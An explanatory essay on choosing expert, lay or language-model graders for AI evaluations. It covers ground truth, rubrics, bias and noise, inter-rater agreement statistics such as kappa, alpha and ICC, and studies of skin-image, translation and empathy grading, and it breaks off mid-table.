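# When AI evaluations need expert graders, and when lay people or language models can do the grading

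## What does it mean to treat a grade as ground truth?

An AI evaluation tests an AI system by giving it an input, such as a question or a task, and scoring the output. A computer program can do the scoring when the output is a number to compare with another number, or code that either passes its tests or fails them. But many outputs, such as a chatbot's advice to a patient or a summary of a contract, have no single correct wording, so a grader has to read them and judge whether they are right, safe or good. Evaluators give that work to specialists, to members of the public paid by the task, and increasingly to language models, which are AI systems that produce text and are often also the systems being tested.

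To treat a grade as ground truth is to assume it is correct and count anything that differs from it as wrong. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that the term has more than one meaning. Strictly, it refers to the true value of whatever the evaluator wants to know, which may be unknown or disputed. In practice, people use stand-ins: "gold labels", which are often an expert's verdicts on a sample of the material, or "silver labels", which combine several people's verdicts, for example by keeping the majority's. Scoring relies on these stand-ins, so ground truth in this working sense is the set of labels that an evaluator treats as correct and scores everything else against.

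The choice of grader matters because expert time is scarce and because an error in the ground truth affects every score based on it. Where the ground truth is wrong, a system that repeats the mistake scores higher than one that gives the right answer. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025), in *Beyond Agreement*, add that developers who equate consensus with correctness risk training models to follow flawed human standards.

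### Items, graders, reference answers and rubrics

Suppose that a patient with back pain writes to a chatbot. She has been taking a painkiller from the pharmacy, she has taken more of it than usual since yesterday, she now feels sick, and she wants to know whether she can have another dose tonight. The reply runs to a few paragraphs and includes a figure for the most that an adult may take in a day. An evaluator could ask for a single mark out of ten. It is more useful to ask four questions:

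1. Is the stated maximum dose right?
2. Does the reply send the patient to emergency care when it should?
3. Is the wording polite?
4. Would the patient understand it?

Each of these is an item, meaning an output together with the question the grader answers about it. (In school testing, the word usually means the question the test taker answers.) NCME's *Assessment Glossary*, a dictionary of testing terms from the National Council on Measurement in Education, calls a single overall mark holistic scoring and a separate score for each important dimension analytic scoring. Separate scores matter here because the four items may well need different people to grade them, and a single mark out of ten would hide that.

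An item can be faulty before any grader sees it. Harvey and colleagues distinguish ambiguous items, where the instructions don't settle what the label should be, from impossible ones, where the material lacks the information needed to decide. The label "polite" is ambiguous unless the instructions specify whose standards apply. The dose item is impossible to grade if the right maximum depends on the patient's weight and she hasn't mentioned it. A better-qualified grader may notice these faults sooner but can't fix them.

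A grader, or rater, is the person or program that judges an output. An expert rater has training or practice in the relevant subject, and a lay rater does not. A crowd worker is a lay rater recruited and paid online for small tasks. A model grader is a language model prompted or trained to grade outputs, which many papers call an LLM judge or an autograder. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also counts code as a grader. It recommends code wherever the task permits, model graders where the task needs flexibility, and human graders sparingly, for validation. The guide describes human grading as the gold standard for quality, but slow and expensive. Model graders are quick, but they can give different verdicts on different runs and need to be calibrated against human graders.

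Reference answers and rubrics make a grader's work easier. A reference answer is a correct answer that the evaluator supplies for comparison. For the dose item, it could be the figure in the medicine's official product information, so the grader only has to compare two numbers. A rubric is a list of written criteria, and the grader marks each one as met or not met, or awards points for it. A rubric for the emergency item might include "the reply tells the patient to seek emergency care today" and "this advice comes before any other". With either aid, the expert does the hard thinking once, when she writes the answer or the criteria, instead of repeating it for every reply.

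But a badly written aid spoils every grade that depends on it. If the doctor's criterion says only "advises the patient to get medical help", a reply that suggests an appointment next week will meet it. Reference answers can also be too strict. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI systems can reproduce published computational results. The grading had rejected 96.12 where the reference answer was 96.124991..., and some of the tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After the testers fixed these faults and ran the model in a less restrictive set-up, it scored 95%. Some of the rise may be due to the new set-up, but the first score was plainly a poor measure of what the model could do.

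### What a grade can be about

The dose item concerns a fact about the world, so the answer does not depend on who grades it. An expert here is someone who knows the fact or knows which source to trust for it, most obviously a pharmacist. Her authority depends on being right about the fact. If she and the product information disagree, someone has to find out which is right, and a vote among pharmacists would not settle it. A lay rater who has the correct figure can also check the reply, at least when the reply states its own figure plainly.

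Whether a patient should go to hospital now or ring their doctor in the morning depends partly on facts, such as how often patients with these symptoms come to serious harm. It also depends on how the medical profession weighs a missed emergency against a needless trip to hospital. The grader is therefore applying a professional standard, and the expert is someone who knows that standard from making such decisions, such as an emergency doctor or a triage nurse. A pharmacologist could know everything about the drug without ever having had to decide whether to send a patient to hospital. Disagreement among competent practitioners is also harder to resolve than disagreement about a dose, because the standard depends partly on their judgement and there may be no document that settles the question.

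A grade for politeness or comprehensibility is meant to measure how the intended audience responds. A reply to a patient is clear if the patient can follow it. A doctor is a poor judge of this, because someone who knows what "hepatic impairment" means cannot easily read the phrase as if they didn't. The right rater is a patient, or a lay person of similar age, schooling and first language. A linguist may be able to explain why a paragraph is hard to read, but is wrong about that paragraph if its intended readers follow it without trouble.

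In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) describe the same choice for a different question, whether a system's output demeans a social group. Sociolinguists are practised at spotting linguistic patterns, members of the group have experience of being the target, and crowd workers cost the least but may need more training to produce good labels. The right choice depends on what the evaluator means by "demeans", so a general ranking of raters by qualification can't settle it. Harvey and colleagues go further and treat the rater's identity as a source of error in itself. If an evaluator wants to know what people prefer, a label from an AI system is the wrong kind of label, regardless of its content. On that view, a model's grade for politeness is a prediction of how people would react. The prediction may be accurate, but evaluators can only show that by comparing it with people's reactions.

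Asking the audience for an opinion is not always enough. A patient may call the reply perfectly clear and still come away with the wrong number of tablets in mind. If the evaluator asks her to say in her own words what she would now take, and when, a grader can mark her answer right or wrong against the pharmacist's figure.

A small change of wording can move an item from one target to another. "Does the stated maximum match the product information?" is a question of fact that nearly anyone with the document can answer. "Is the stated maximum safe for this patient?" calls for clinical judgement, because she has already taken too much and feels sick. Items also differ in how much inference they require. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026), which is about tutoring data, contrasts low-inference judgements, such as whether a tutor mentioned the student's name, with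 high-inference ones, such as whether a silent student is thinking or distracted. Anybody can see whether the chatbot's reply contains the word "emergency", but it takes a high-inference judgement to decide whether the warning is urgent enough when it comes after three paragraphs about stretching exercises.

### Random and systematic error

All kinds of graders make mistakes, and the remedy depends on the type of mistake. Random error has no pattern. For example, a tired rater may click the wrong box, or a borderline reply may get a 6 on Monday and a 7 on Tuesday. Systematic error pushes grades consistently in one direction, for reasons unrelated to the quality the evaluator wants to measure. Thomas and colleagues call random error noise and systematic error bias.

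In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) explain the difference with a ruler. Each measurement of a person's height is the true height plus some error. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average gets closer to the true height as more measurements are taken. But if the first two centimetres of the ruler have broken off and nobody corrects for this bias, the average of a thousand measurements will be very precise but two centimetres too high.

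The same arithmetic applies to grades. Write each grade as *t* + *b* + *e*, where *t* is the true value, *b* is a bias that all the graders share, and *e* is a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the random errors are independent of one another, the average of *N* grades misses the true value by an expected squared error of

*b*² + σ²/*N*.

Adding graders shrinks the second term, the variance, but not the first, the squared bias. Suppose patients in general would give the reply 5 out of 10 for clarity, but the evaluator has recruited only university graduates, who rate it 2 points higher on average. If the graduates' individual grades have a standard deviation of 2, one graduate's grade has an expected squared error of 4 + 4 = 8. Averaging the grades of sixteen graduates reduces the error to 4.25, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 4.04. Recruiting more graduates can't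 bring it below 4, because their average approaches 7 rather than 5. A majority vote on yes-or-no items has the same weakness. If most lay raters believe in an outdated maximum dose, asking more of them makes the outdated figure more likely to win.

Whether an error counts as random or systematic depends on what the evaluator averages over. If a harsh rater takes a point off everything, averaging ten of her grades leaves that error in place, but averaging the grades of ten raters, some harsh and some lenient, cancels much of it. Likewise, averaging a hundred runs of one model evens out the variation between runs but does not remove errors the model makes every time. Using a pool of different models instead helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

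### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent gradings of the same items agree. Validity is how well a grade measures what the evaluator wants to measure. Borrowing from political science, Jacobs and Wallach sum up reliability as "can it be repeated?" and validity as "is it right?" They liken reliability to precision in statistics and validity to the absence of bias.

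Reliability is much the easier of the two to check. The evaluator can have one person grade the same replies twice, some weeks apart, or have several people grade them separately, and calculate how often the verdicts match, usually correcting for matches that would occur by chance. This doesn't require knowing the right answers. Poor reliability on a question of fact is a bad sign, because if two graders differ over the dose, at least one of them is wrong. Good reliability is much weaker evidence that the grades are right, since people can agree on an error. Thomas and colleagues give the case of annotators who take "student engagement" to mean raising one's hand. They will agree almost perfectly but miss every student who is quietly absorbed in the lesson. Similarly, if an evaluator defined politeness as the presence of "please" or "sorry", graders would hardly ever differ, but a curt or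 patronising reply would pass if it contained either word.

In that last case the graders have done nothing wrong. Wallach and colleagues separate the steps at which a measurement can fail. Someone starts with a broad concept, narrows it to an explicit definition, builds an instrument to match it (guidelines, graders, scoring rules), and applies the instrument to get results. Choosing between an expert, a lay person and a model is part of building the instrument. If the definition of politeness was poor, better graders will only apply it more faithfully. Patients and nurses can help with the definition even if they never grade a reply.

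Validity is easy to check when there is a fact to look up. Wallach and colleagues observe that a concept like politeness has no directly observable and universally accepted labels, so the evaluator has to gather several kinds of evidence. Jacobs and Wallach list seven kinds. For example, an evaluator can check whether the criteria cover everything that belongs to the concept, whether clarity grades merely track the length of the reply, or whether patients take the correct dose after reading replies that raters called clear. Jacobs and Wallach insist that validity is always a matter of degree.

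Researchers often check a new measure by comparing it with an existing one. Jacobs and Wallach warn that this can create a false sense of security if nobody has properly validated the older measure. If a model grader reproduces crowd workers' verdicts on the emergency item, the match shows that it can replace those workers. But if the workers don't know which symptoms are dangerous, the match is very weak evidence of whether the patient should have gone to hospital.

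## How is agreement between raters measured, and what can the numbers hide?

Suppose two doctors read the same 100 chatbot replies and mark each one pass or fail for how it handles a possible emergency. The simplest way to measure their agreement is to divide the number of matching verdicts by the total number of replies. McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, describes this as the traditional measure and calls it percent agreement, though it is also known as raw agreement. It is easy to understand, but two raters who were only guessing would still match some of the time.

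How often two raters agree by chance depends on how often they use each label. Raters who choose between two labels by tossing a coin will agree on about half the items, but chance agreement is higher when they use one label much more than the other. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of a label that applies to 95% of items. If two raters each assign it at random to 95% of items, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the items. An observed agreement of 90% would then be slightly worse than chance.

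### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. Its formula is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement that would result if each rater used each label as often as before, but at random. The top of the fraction is how far the raters beat chance, and the bottom is how far they could have beaten it. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. It suits two raters and labels with no order to them.

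Here are two sets of 100 replies on which the doctors have the same raw agreement:

| | Balanced set | Skewed set |
|---|---|---|
| Both doctors pass the reply | 45 | 85 |
| Only the first doctor passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second doctor passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Both doctors fail it | 45 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the balanced set, each doctor passes half the replies, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is 0.4/0.5 = 0.80. In the skewed set, each doctor passes 90 replies, so chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.08/0.18 = 0.44.

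The lower figure reflects a real problem. In the skewed set, the first doctor failed ten replies, and the second doctor failed only five of those. If the evaluation is meant to catch dangerous replies, the doctors disagree about many of the cases that matter, and the 85 easy passes hide that disagreement.

With even more skew, kappa can become almost uninformative. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to 20 extracts from medical records. On one item they had 97% agreement but a kappa of 0.027 (in Fleiss' version, which allows more than two raters). The extracts gave them hardly any chance to show that they could tell a yes from a no, so the low kappa doesn't mean they were careless. On five other items every rater gave the same answer every time, and kappa was undefined because its formula divides zero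 by zero. An evaluator should therefore publish the raw agreement and the label counts next to kappa.

Kappa can also be higher for raters who differ more in strictness. Suppose two pairs of raters each agree on 60 replies out of 100. In the first pair, one rater passes 60 replies and the other passes 70, and kappa is 0.13. In the second, they pass 60 and 30, and kappa is 0.26. The second pair scores higher because the larger difference in strictness lowers the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ. Critics add that raters don't guess at random when they are unsure, so *p*ₑ is a conventional baseline, not a measurement of how often raters agreed by luck.

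Sometimes the evaluator already trusts one rater and wants to know how well another, often a model, reproduces her verdicts. Macro-F1 suits that case. For each label, F1 is

2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* is the number of items to which both raters gave the label, *FP* the number to which only the tested rater gave it, and *FN* the number to which only the trusted rater gave it. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. In the balanced set it is 0.90. In the skewed set F1 is 0.94 for passes but 0.50 for fails, which makes a macro-F1 of 0.72. A lazy grader that passed everything would match the trusted doctor on 90% of the skewed set, but its macro-F1 would be 0.47 and its kappa would be 0.

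### Ordered labels, larger groups and numerical scores

Cohen's kappa treats all disagreements as equally bad. That is a poor fit if the doctors are choosing between "stay at home", "see a doctor this week" and "go to hospital now", since confusing home with hospital is much worse than confusing two neighbouring labels. Weighted kappa handles ordered labels like these:

κ_w = 1 − Σ*wo* / Σ*we*.

Here *o* is the share of items with a given pair of labels, *e* is the share expected by chance, and the weight *w* is the penalty for that pair. The penalty is zero when the labels match. Otherwise it usually grows with the distance between the labels (on a three-point scale, 1 for neighbours and 2 for the extremes) or with the square of that distance (1 and 4). The choice changes the result, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports the weights.

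Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It is

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the average distance between two labels that different raters gave the same item, and *D*ₑ is the average distance between two labels picked at random from the whole pool. The evaluator chooses a distance to fit the data. For unordered labels it is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For scores it is the squared difference. For ordered labels, as Haldar and Hockenmaier explain, it depends on how many of the ratings fall between the two labels. Alpha works for any number of raters and tolerates gaps, which makes it useful for crowd work, where each worker grades only some of the items. For the doctors' two sets it gives 0.80 and 0.44, the same as kappa, because both doctors use each label equally often. When raters differ in strictness the two measures drift apart, since alpha pools everyone's labels and Cohen's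 kappa keeps each rater's habits separate.

For marks out of ten or a hundred, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. The idea is to split the variance of the scores into a part that comes from real differences between items, a part that comes from some raters being harsher than others, and a leftover part. For a single rater, the ICC for absolute agreement is

σ²(items) / [σ²(items) + σ²(raters) + σ²(leftover)].

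The ICC for consistency leaves out the rater term, so it ignores harshness. If the three variances are 4, 2 and 2, the ICC is 0.50 for absolute agreement and 0.67 for consistency. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating both, because a higher figure for consistency is a sign of systematic error. Ordinary (Pearson) correlation also ignores harshness, so a model that scores every reply exactly two points above the doctor correlates perfectly with her. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) lists ten forms of ICC and asks researchers to specify which one they used. Without that information, an ICC of 0.8 could describe the reliability of one typical rater or of the average of fifty.

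### What counts as good agreement

Researchers often describe kappa values in words. On the best-known scale, which Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything above that is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch gave no evidence for these cut-offs. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently observers classify broken shoulders, uses the scale but describes its categories as arbitrary. *Observational Review and Analysis of Concussion*, in which researchers rated videos of rugby league, uses a stricter scale by McHugh, on which 0.40 to 0.59 is "weak". The doctors' 0.44 would therefore be "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale but "weak" on McHugh's.

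The labels on Landis and Koch's scale also mislead because equally accurate raters can get very different kappas. Suppose two raters each judge 85% of items correctly and make their mistakes independently. With two equally common labels, their kappa is 0.49. With ten equally common labels, it is 0.69, because chance matches are rarer. With two labels, one of which is right for 90% of the items, it is 0.26. The scale would call these levels of agreement moderate, substantial and fair, although the raters are equally accurate in all three cases.

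Whether a kappa is high enough depends on what the grades are for. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* makes this point about kappa in general, and it also applies to AI evaluation. A kappa of 0.6 may be plenty for comparing two chatbots over thousands of replies but far too low for deciding whether to send one particular reply to a patient.

### Averaging raters, and the cap that unreliable labels set

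Averaging several raters reduces random error, and the Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much reliability the evaluator gains. If one rater has reliability *r*, meaning that a share *r* of the variance in her grades comes from true differences between items, then the average of *k* such raters has reliability

*r*ₖ = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

Averaging the scores of *k* raters divides the error variance by *k* and leaves the true variance between items unchanged. A rater with reliability 0.5 has as much error variance as true variance, so the average of three such raters has a reliability of 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75. Reaching 0.9 would take nine raters.

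The average of many raters' scores can be highly reliable even when a single rater's scores are not. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, one group of 265 people rated the accuracy of information. The ICC was 0.31 for a single rater and 0.99 for the group's average, as the formula predicts. But the formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If they all overrate long replies, their grades will rise and fall together, and the formula will count this shared bias as reliability.

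Unreliable labels also limit how well any grader can score when tested against them. If a human grade is the true value plus independent random error, its correlation with the true value is the square root of its reliability. A grader that gave the true value every time would therefore correlate only about 0.71 (√0.5) with a single rater of reliability 0.5, and about 0.87 (√0.75) with the average of three such raters. Two of these raters would correlate only 0.5 with each other, because both sets of grades contain errors.

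A model grader that correlates 0.65 with a single rater of this kind is close to the maximum of 0.71 and does better than a second human would, though the figure looks mediocre. The maximum can be low even when the raters are experts, as illustrated by physicians' disagreements in HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots. A correlation clearly above 0.71 should worry the evaluator. Unless the sample is small or the reliability estimate is wrong, the model most likely makes some of the same mistakes as the rater.

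A model grader's correlation with human raters can also look artificially high when the raters are very unsure, for example on a subjective task with poor documentation, according to work by Elangovan and others cited in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025). Evaluations should therefore publish the agreement among the human raters alongside any figure for the model.

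### Right about the averages, wrong about the answers

An evaluator can check a model grader against people at two levels. To measure item-level agreement, the evaluator compares the model's verdict with a human's on each reply. To measure system-level agreement, the evaluator compares average scores. For example, people and the model each score ten chatbots, and the evaluator correlates the two lists of ten averages. A model grader's averages can track people's very closely even when it gets a large share of individual replies wrong.

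To see why, suppose a grader gives the wrong verdict on a random 30% of replies. A chatbot whose true pass rate is *p* will get a measured pass rate of 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), or 0.3 + 0.4*p*. If the ten chatbots have true pass rates from 50% to 95%, in steps of five points, their measured rates will run from about 50% to 68%. The gaps shrink, but the order stays mostly the same, and with 1,000 replies from each chatbot the true and measured rates correlate at about 0.97. This grader is therefore good enough for ranking the chatbots, but not for checking whether a particular patient got safe advice, since nearly one verdict in three is wrong. The measured pass rates can't be taken at face value either, because the best chatbot appears to fail about a third of the time when it actually fails 5% of the time.

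Conversely, a grader can be right about almost every reply and still rank two chatbots in the wrong order. Suppose that chatbots A and B answer the same questions, and that A deserves a pass on 82% of its replies and B on 80%. The grader makes only one kind of mistake: it wrongly passes another 5% of B's replies because they sound confident. B now scores 85% and beats A, although the grader is right about 97.5% of all the replies. Errors that favour one system don't cancel out in an average the way random errors mostly do. An evaluator therefore has to check the grader for the purpose she will use it for, whether that is judging single replies or ranking systems.

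### Model graders that contradict themselves

Reliability includes a grader's agreement with itself. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested this in three models with downloadable weights: Llama 3.1, Qwen 3, and a smaller model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They ran each model three times on the same material with the same prompt and settings, and calculated alpha across the runs.

On SummaC, where the grader decides whether a summary is consistent with its source article, Llama's alpha was 0.33, DeepSeek's 0.63 and Qwen's 0.79. On MT-Bench, where the grader picks the better of two chatbot conversations or declares a tie, the figures fell to 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Qwen, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict all three times on only 61.3% of the comparisons. On SummEval, where the models marked summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek and Qwen were fairly steady on coherence and factual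 consistency, but all three models were unsteady on fluency. This may be partly because most of the summaries were fluent, which would lower alpha just as the skewed labels lowered the doctors' kappa.

Models vary like this because they choose each word with some randomness. An evaluator can switch the randomness off and get identical verdicts every time, but that only hides how close the model was to giving a different verdict. Haldar and Hockenmaier argue that it also makes the verdicts worse. They measured this on SummaC with balanced accuracy, which averages the share of good summaries and the share of bad summaries that the grader labels correctly. Switching off the randomness lowered Qwen's balanced accuracy from 79.4% to 79.2% and Llama's from 59.1% to 58.4%. These drops are no bigger than the usual spread between runs, so the evidence of harm is weak. Taking the majority verdict of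 three runs had a larger effect, raising Qwen to 80.6%, Llama to 61.4%, and DeepSeek from 69.8% to 72.3%.

These benchmarks don't record how often human raters contradict themselves, so they don't show that models are less consistent than people. The three models are also well behind current ones, and newer graders may be more consistent. But running a grader three times on a sample of items costs little, and an evaluator who doesn't do this can't know how much of a score is due to chance.

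The MT-Bench results also show the effect of correcting for chance. Human raters matched the majority human vote 82.7% of the time, but the alpha between them was only 0.478. Qwen matched people 71.9% of the time, with an alpha of 0.426. Qwen therefore trails the human raters by almost 11 percentage points on accuracy but by only 0.05 on alpha. The two measures are not strictly comparable, since accuracy uses the majority vote and alpha uses pairs of raters, but a reader who saw only the accuracy figures would probably think Qwen was much further behind than a reader who saw only the alphas.

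### Changing the grading scale

A model's score can also depend on the grading scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items three times, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks, and raters could use fractions on every scale. If the scales differed only in their units, the choice of scale would make no difference once the scores were converted to a common range.

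The choice of rating scale affected agreement between the students and the models. The ICC between the students' average and the models' average was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Each model's scores were also inconsistent across scales, mostly on open-ended tasks. The average ICC between a model's scores on the three scales was 0.949 for ToxiGen, which is about toxic language, but 0.740 for MT-Bench. So two studies that used the same model grader with different scales may not be comparable.

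Li and colleagues find 0–5 the best scale overall, but the evidence for a general rule is weak. Agreement was highest with 0–10 on MT-Bench and with 0–100 on STS-B, where raters judge how similar two sentences are. The poor overall result for 0–10 also comes largely from the six male students. Their agreement with the models fell from 0.839 on 0–5 to 0.751 on 0–10, while the women's fell only from 0.831 to 0.805. The men also agreed less with one another on 0–10, so a few individuals may account for much of the effect.

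The overall figures hide large differences between tasks. On the 0–5 scale, the ICC between students and models was 0.905 for STS-B but only 0.582 for SummEval and 0.517 for MT-Bench. Yet the models' scores were on average closer to the students' on MT-Bench (8.5% of the scale apart) than on STS-B (10.2%). This can happen because an ICC measures disagreement between raters relative to the differences between items. If most answers deserve similar marks, a grader can stay close to the human score on every answer and still be bad at telling a better answer from a worse one.

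Pooling items from different datasets can also hide a gap in reliability between groups of raters. Over all 150 items on the 0–5 scale, the panel of models had an ICC of 0.944, almost equal to the students' 0.957. On SummEval alone, the models' ICC was 0.573 and the students' was 0.930. The student panel was twice as large, which makes its average more reliable. But if these ICCs are for the panels' averages, the Spearman-Brown formula implies a reliability of about 0.18 for a single model and 0.53 for a single student, so panel size explains only part of the gap.

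### Agreement on a wrong answer

None of these coefficients depends on the right answer. *Concordance Analysis* (2011), a tutorial in a German medical journal, covers only how closely ratings agree, not whether they are correct. If two lay raters both remembered the same outdated maximum dose for the painkiller, they could pass and fail exactly the same replies, and their raw agreement, kappa and alpha would all be 1. Alpha would fall if a pharmacist who knows the current figure joined them. An evaluator who then removed the rater who disagreed, to raise agreement, would remove the only one who was right.

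Real raters can also agree more within their own group than with another group. On SummEval, Haldar and Hockenmaier found alphas of 0.48 to 0.51 among crowd workers, but at most 0.247 between crowd workers and experts. On relevance, meaning whether a summary keeps the important points, the crowd workers agreed with one another more than the experts, who had an alpha of 0.398. An evaluator who chose the group with the higher alpha would therefore choose the crowd, but the alphas don't show whether the crowd judges relevance better or merely shares a simpler idea of it. Model graders can share mistakes too, and then their agreement is equally poor evidence that they are right. To find out who is right, the evaluator needs information from outside the ratings, such as the official dose or a record of what happened to the patients.

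## What makes an item need an expert rather than a lay rater?

Anyone who can spell will notice a spelling mistake, but most readers can't tell when a reply gives the wrong maximum dose. Four features of an item help to predict whether a lay rater is good enough: whether the error is visible on the page, whether spotting it takes outside knowledge, whether the grading standard is written down, and how good the outputs already are. The evidence comes from studies in which experts and lay people judged the same material, including skin photographs, translations, supportive messages and search results.

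### Errors that are visible on the page

In *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) had experts and lay people check the same skin images for three kinds of fault. They wanted to clean up image collections that researchers use to test diagnostic AI. An algorithm listed the images most likely to be faulty, and the graders answered yes-or-no questions about whether an image was irrelevant to the collection, whether two images were near duplicates, and whether the diagnosis on the label was wrong. Three practising experts, one of them a board-certified dermatologist, checked six collections, and three lay people repeated the work on three of these.

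The test was whether two experts agreed with each other more than an expert agreed with a lay person, measured by Cohen's kappa. The best evidence on near duplicates comes from SD-128, the largest collection, with 5,619 images and more than 150 duplicates. Lay people did about as well as experts there. Experts agreed better with one another in the two small collections, but those had hardly any duplicates. For irrelevant images, the only sizeable gap was in SD-128, where the experts also agreed poorly among themselves. For wrong diagnoses, experts agreed somewhat more with each other than with lay people.

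We would expect this if the need for an expert depends on whether the evidence is in the item itself. A grader can see that two photographs show the same mole by looking at both, but to see that the label "melanoma" is wrong, she has to know what a melanoma looks like, which she can't learn from the photograph. However, three lay people are a small sample, and Gröger and colleagues describe their findings on duplicates as hints.

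The experts also had trouble with the diagnoses. In DDI, a collection of 656 images, at least two of the three experts thought that 43 labels were wrong, but all three agreed on only 8 of these. By contrast, all three agreed on 156 of the 167 near duplicates that at least two of them identified in SD-128. Part of the reason is that a photograph may not contain enough information to settle the diagnosis. Some of the labels came from biopsies, and Gröger and colleagues warn against correcting those by eye, since a biopsy is a better source of truth.

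### Errors that take outside knowledge to spot

A mistranslation can be good English, so finding it requires reading the original and noticing that the meanings differ. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) tested how much this matters, using news texts from the 2020 round of WMT, a yearly machine translation competition. The study compared ten translations of the same texts from English into German, and ten from Chinese into English. Most were by leading machine systems, but three of the German translations and two of the English ones were by humans.

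Professional translators marked the errors in each segment, which is roughly a sentence, and gave every error a category and a severity. A major error cost 5 points, a minor one 1 point, minor punctuation 0.1, and a segment too garbled to analyse 25. They marked at most five errors per segment. For comparison, crowd workers and a separate group of professionals simply scored the segments from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). Here are some of the averages for German:

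| Translation | Crowd score (0–6) | Professional score (0–6) | Error points (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Worst machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

With either method, the professionals ranked all three human translations above all seven machine ones. The crowd ranked two machine translations above the human paraphrase, which linguists had produced by rewording an existing translation as freely as they could. Freitag and colleagues think this suggests that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the original. On the Chinese texts, the crowd's ranking differed more from the professionals'. The crowd ranked first a machine system that came seventh on error points, and it put one of the two human translations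 seventh, although professionals' error points placed it second.

The crowd and the professionals used the same 0–6 scale, so the scale can't explain the difference between them. The professionals had the advantage of three ratings per segment to the crowd's one, but random error mostly averages out over more than a thousand segments.

WMT's official rankings differed even more from the professionals' error marking. Freitag and colleagues report a low correlation for German and a negative one for Chinese into English, and they blame crowd workers for much of this, but the data are less clear-cut. WMT's raters for German were researchers and translators, not a crowd, and they still ranked the paraphrase last of the ten. WMT did use a crowd for the Chinese texts, but these workers compared each output with a reference translation rather than the Chinese original. The negative correlation also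 depends heavily on one human translation, which the crowd ranked last. The published scores for the eight machine systems alone give a weak positive correlation of about 0.3. So the comparison on the 0–6 scale is better evidence about expertise than the official rankings.

The error marking also helps explain why outside knowledge mattered. In the translations from Chinese, 69% of the accuracy errors were major, compared with 11% of the fluency errors. For German, the figures were 24% and 2%. A reader who knows only the target language can find clumsy phrases, but most of the major errors concerned meaning, and finding those requires understanding the original.

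The two groups of professionals mostly agreed on the ranking of the systems, but their scores for single segments had a rank correlation of only about 0.5. The study also uses the professionals' error marking as the standard, so it can't show that the marking is right. One reason to trust the marking is that the professionals had to point to each error, so another translator can check whether the error is there.

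### Why better outputs are harder to grade

In the table above, the crowd scored the best human translation and the worst machine translation less than half a point apart, while the professionals scored them 1.84 points apart. Freitag and colleagues argue that inexperienced raters give a useful signal while translations are poor, but noise and bias can obscure that signal as translations improve. Broken grammar is easy to see, so anyone will give low marks to a system that produces a lot of it. Once a system writes fluently, most of its remaining mistakes are the sort a lay rater misses.

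The study did not test this directly, because it included only good systems. A direct test would give the same raters weak and strong translations and check whether the gap between crowd and professionals is wider for the strong ones. The argument is still plausible, and it means that an evaluator who finds that crowd workers can tell good medical replies from bad ones can't assume they will still be able to with next year's chatbot. Freitag and colleagues also found that by 2020 many automatic metrics, which score a translation by computer, already tracked the professionals' ranking better than WMT's human ratings did.

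### Standards that are not written down

Some items require no outside facts, but the grader still has to know how to weigh what is in the text. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, studied 200 text conversations, 50 from each of four datasets, in which one person describes a personal problem and another responds. Each dataset had its own framework for rating the responses, and the four frameworks had 21 criteria in total. Some criteria cover whether the response gives practical advice or asks about the person's experiences, and others cover whether it shows understanding or dismisses the person's feelings.

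Three experts in communication rated every conversation in the sample. The team compared their ratings with those of crowd workers and of three language models, and did most of the analysis with one of the models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured agreement on each criterion by weighted kappa with squared penalties:

| Pair | Lowest kappa | Median | Highest kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
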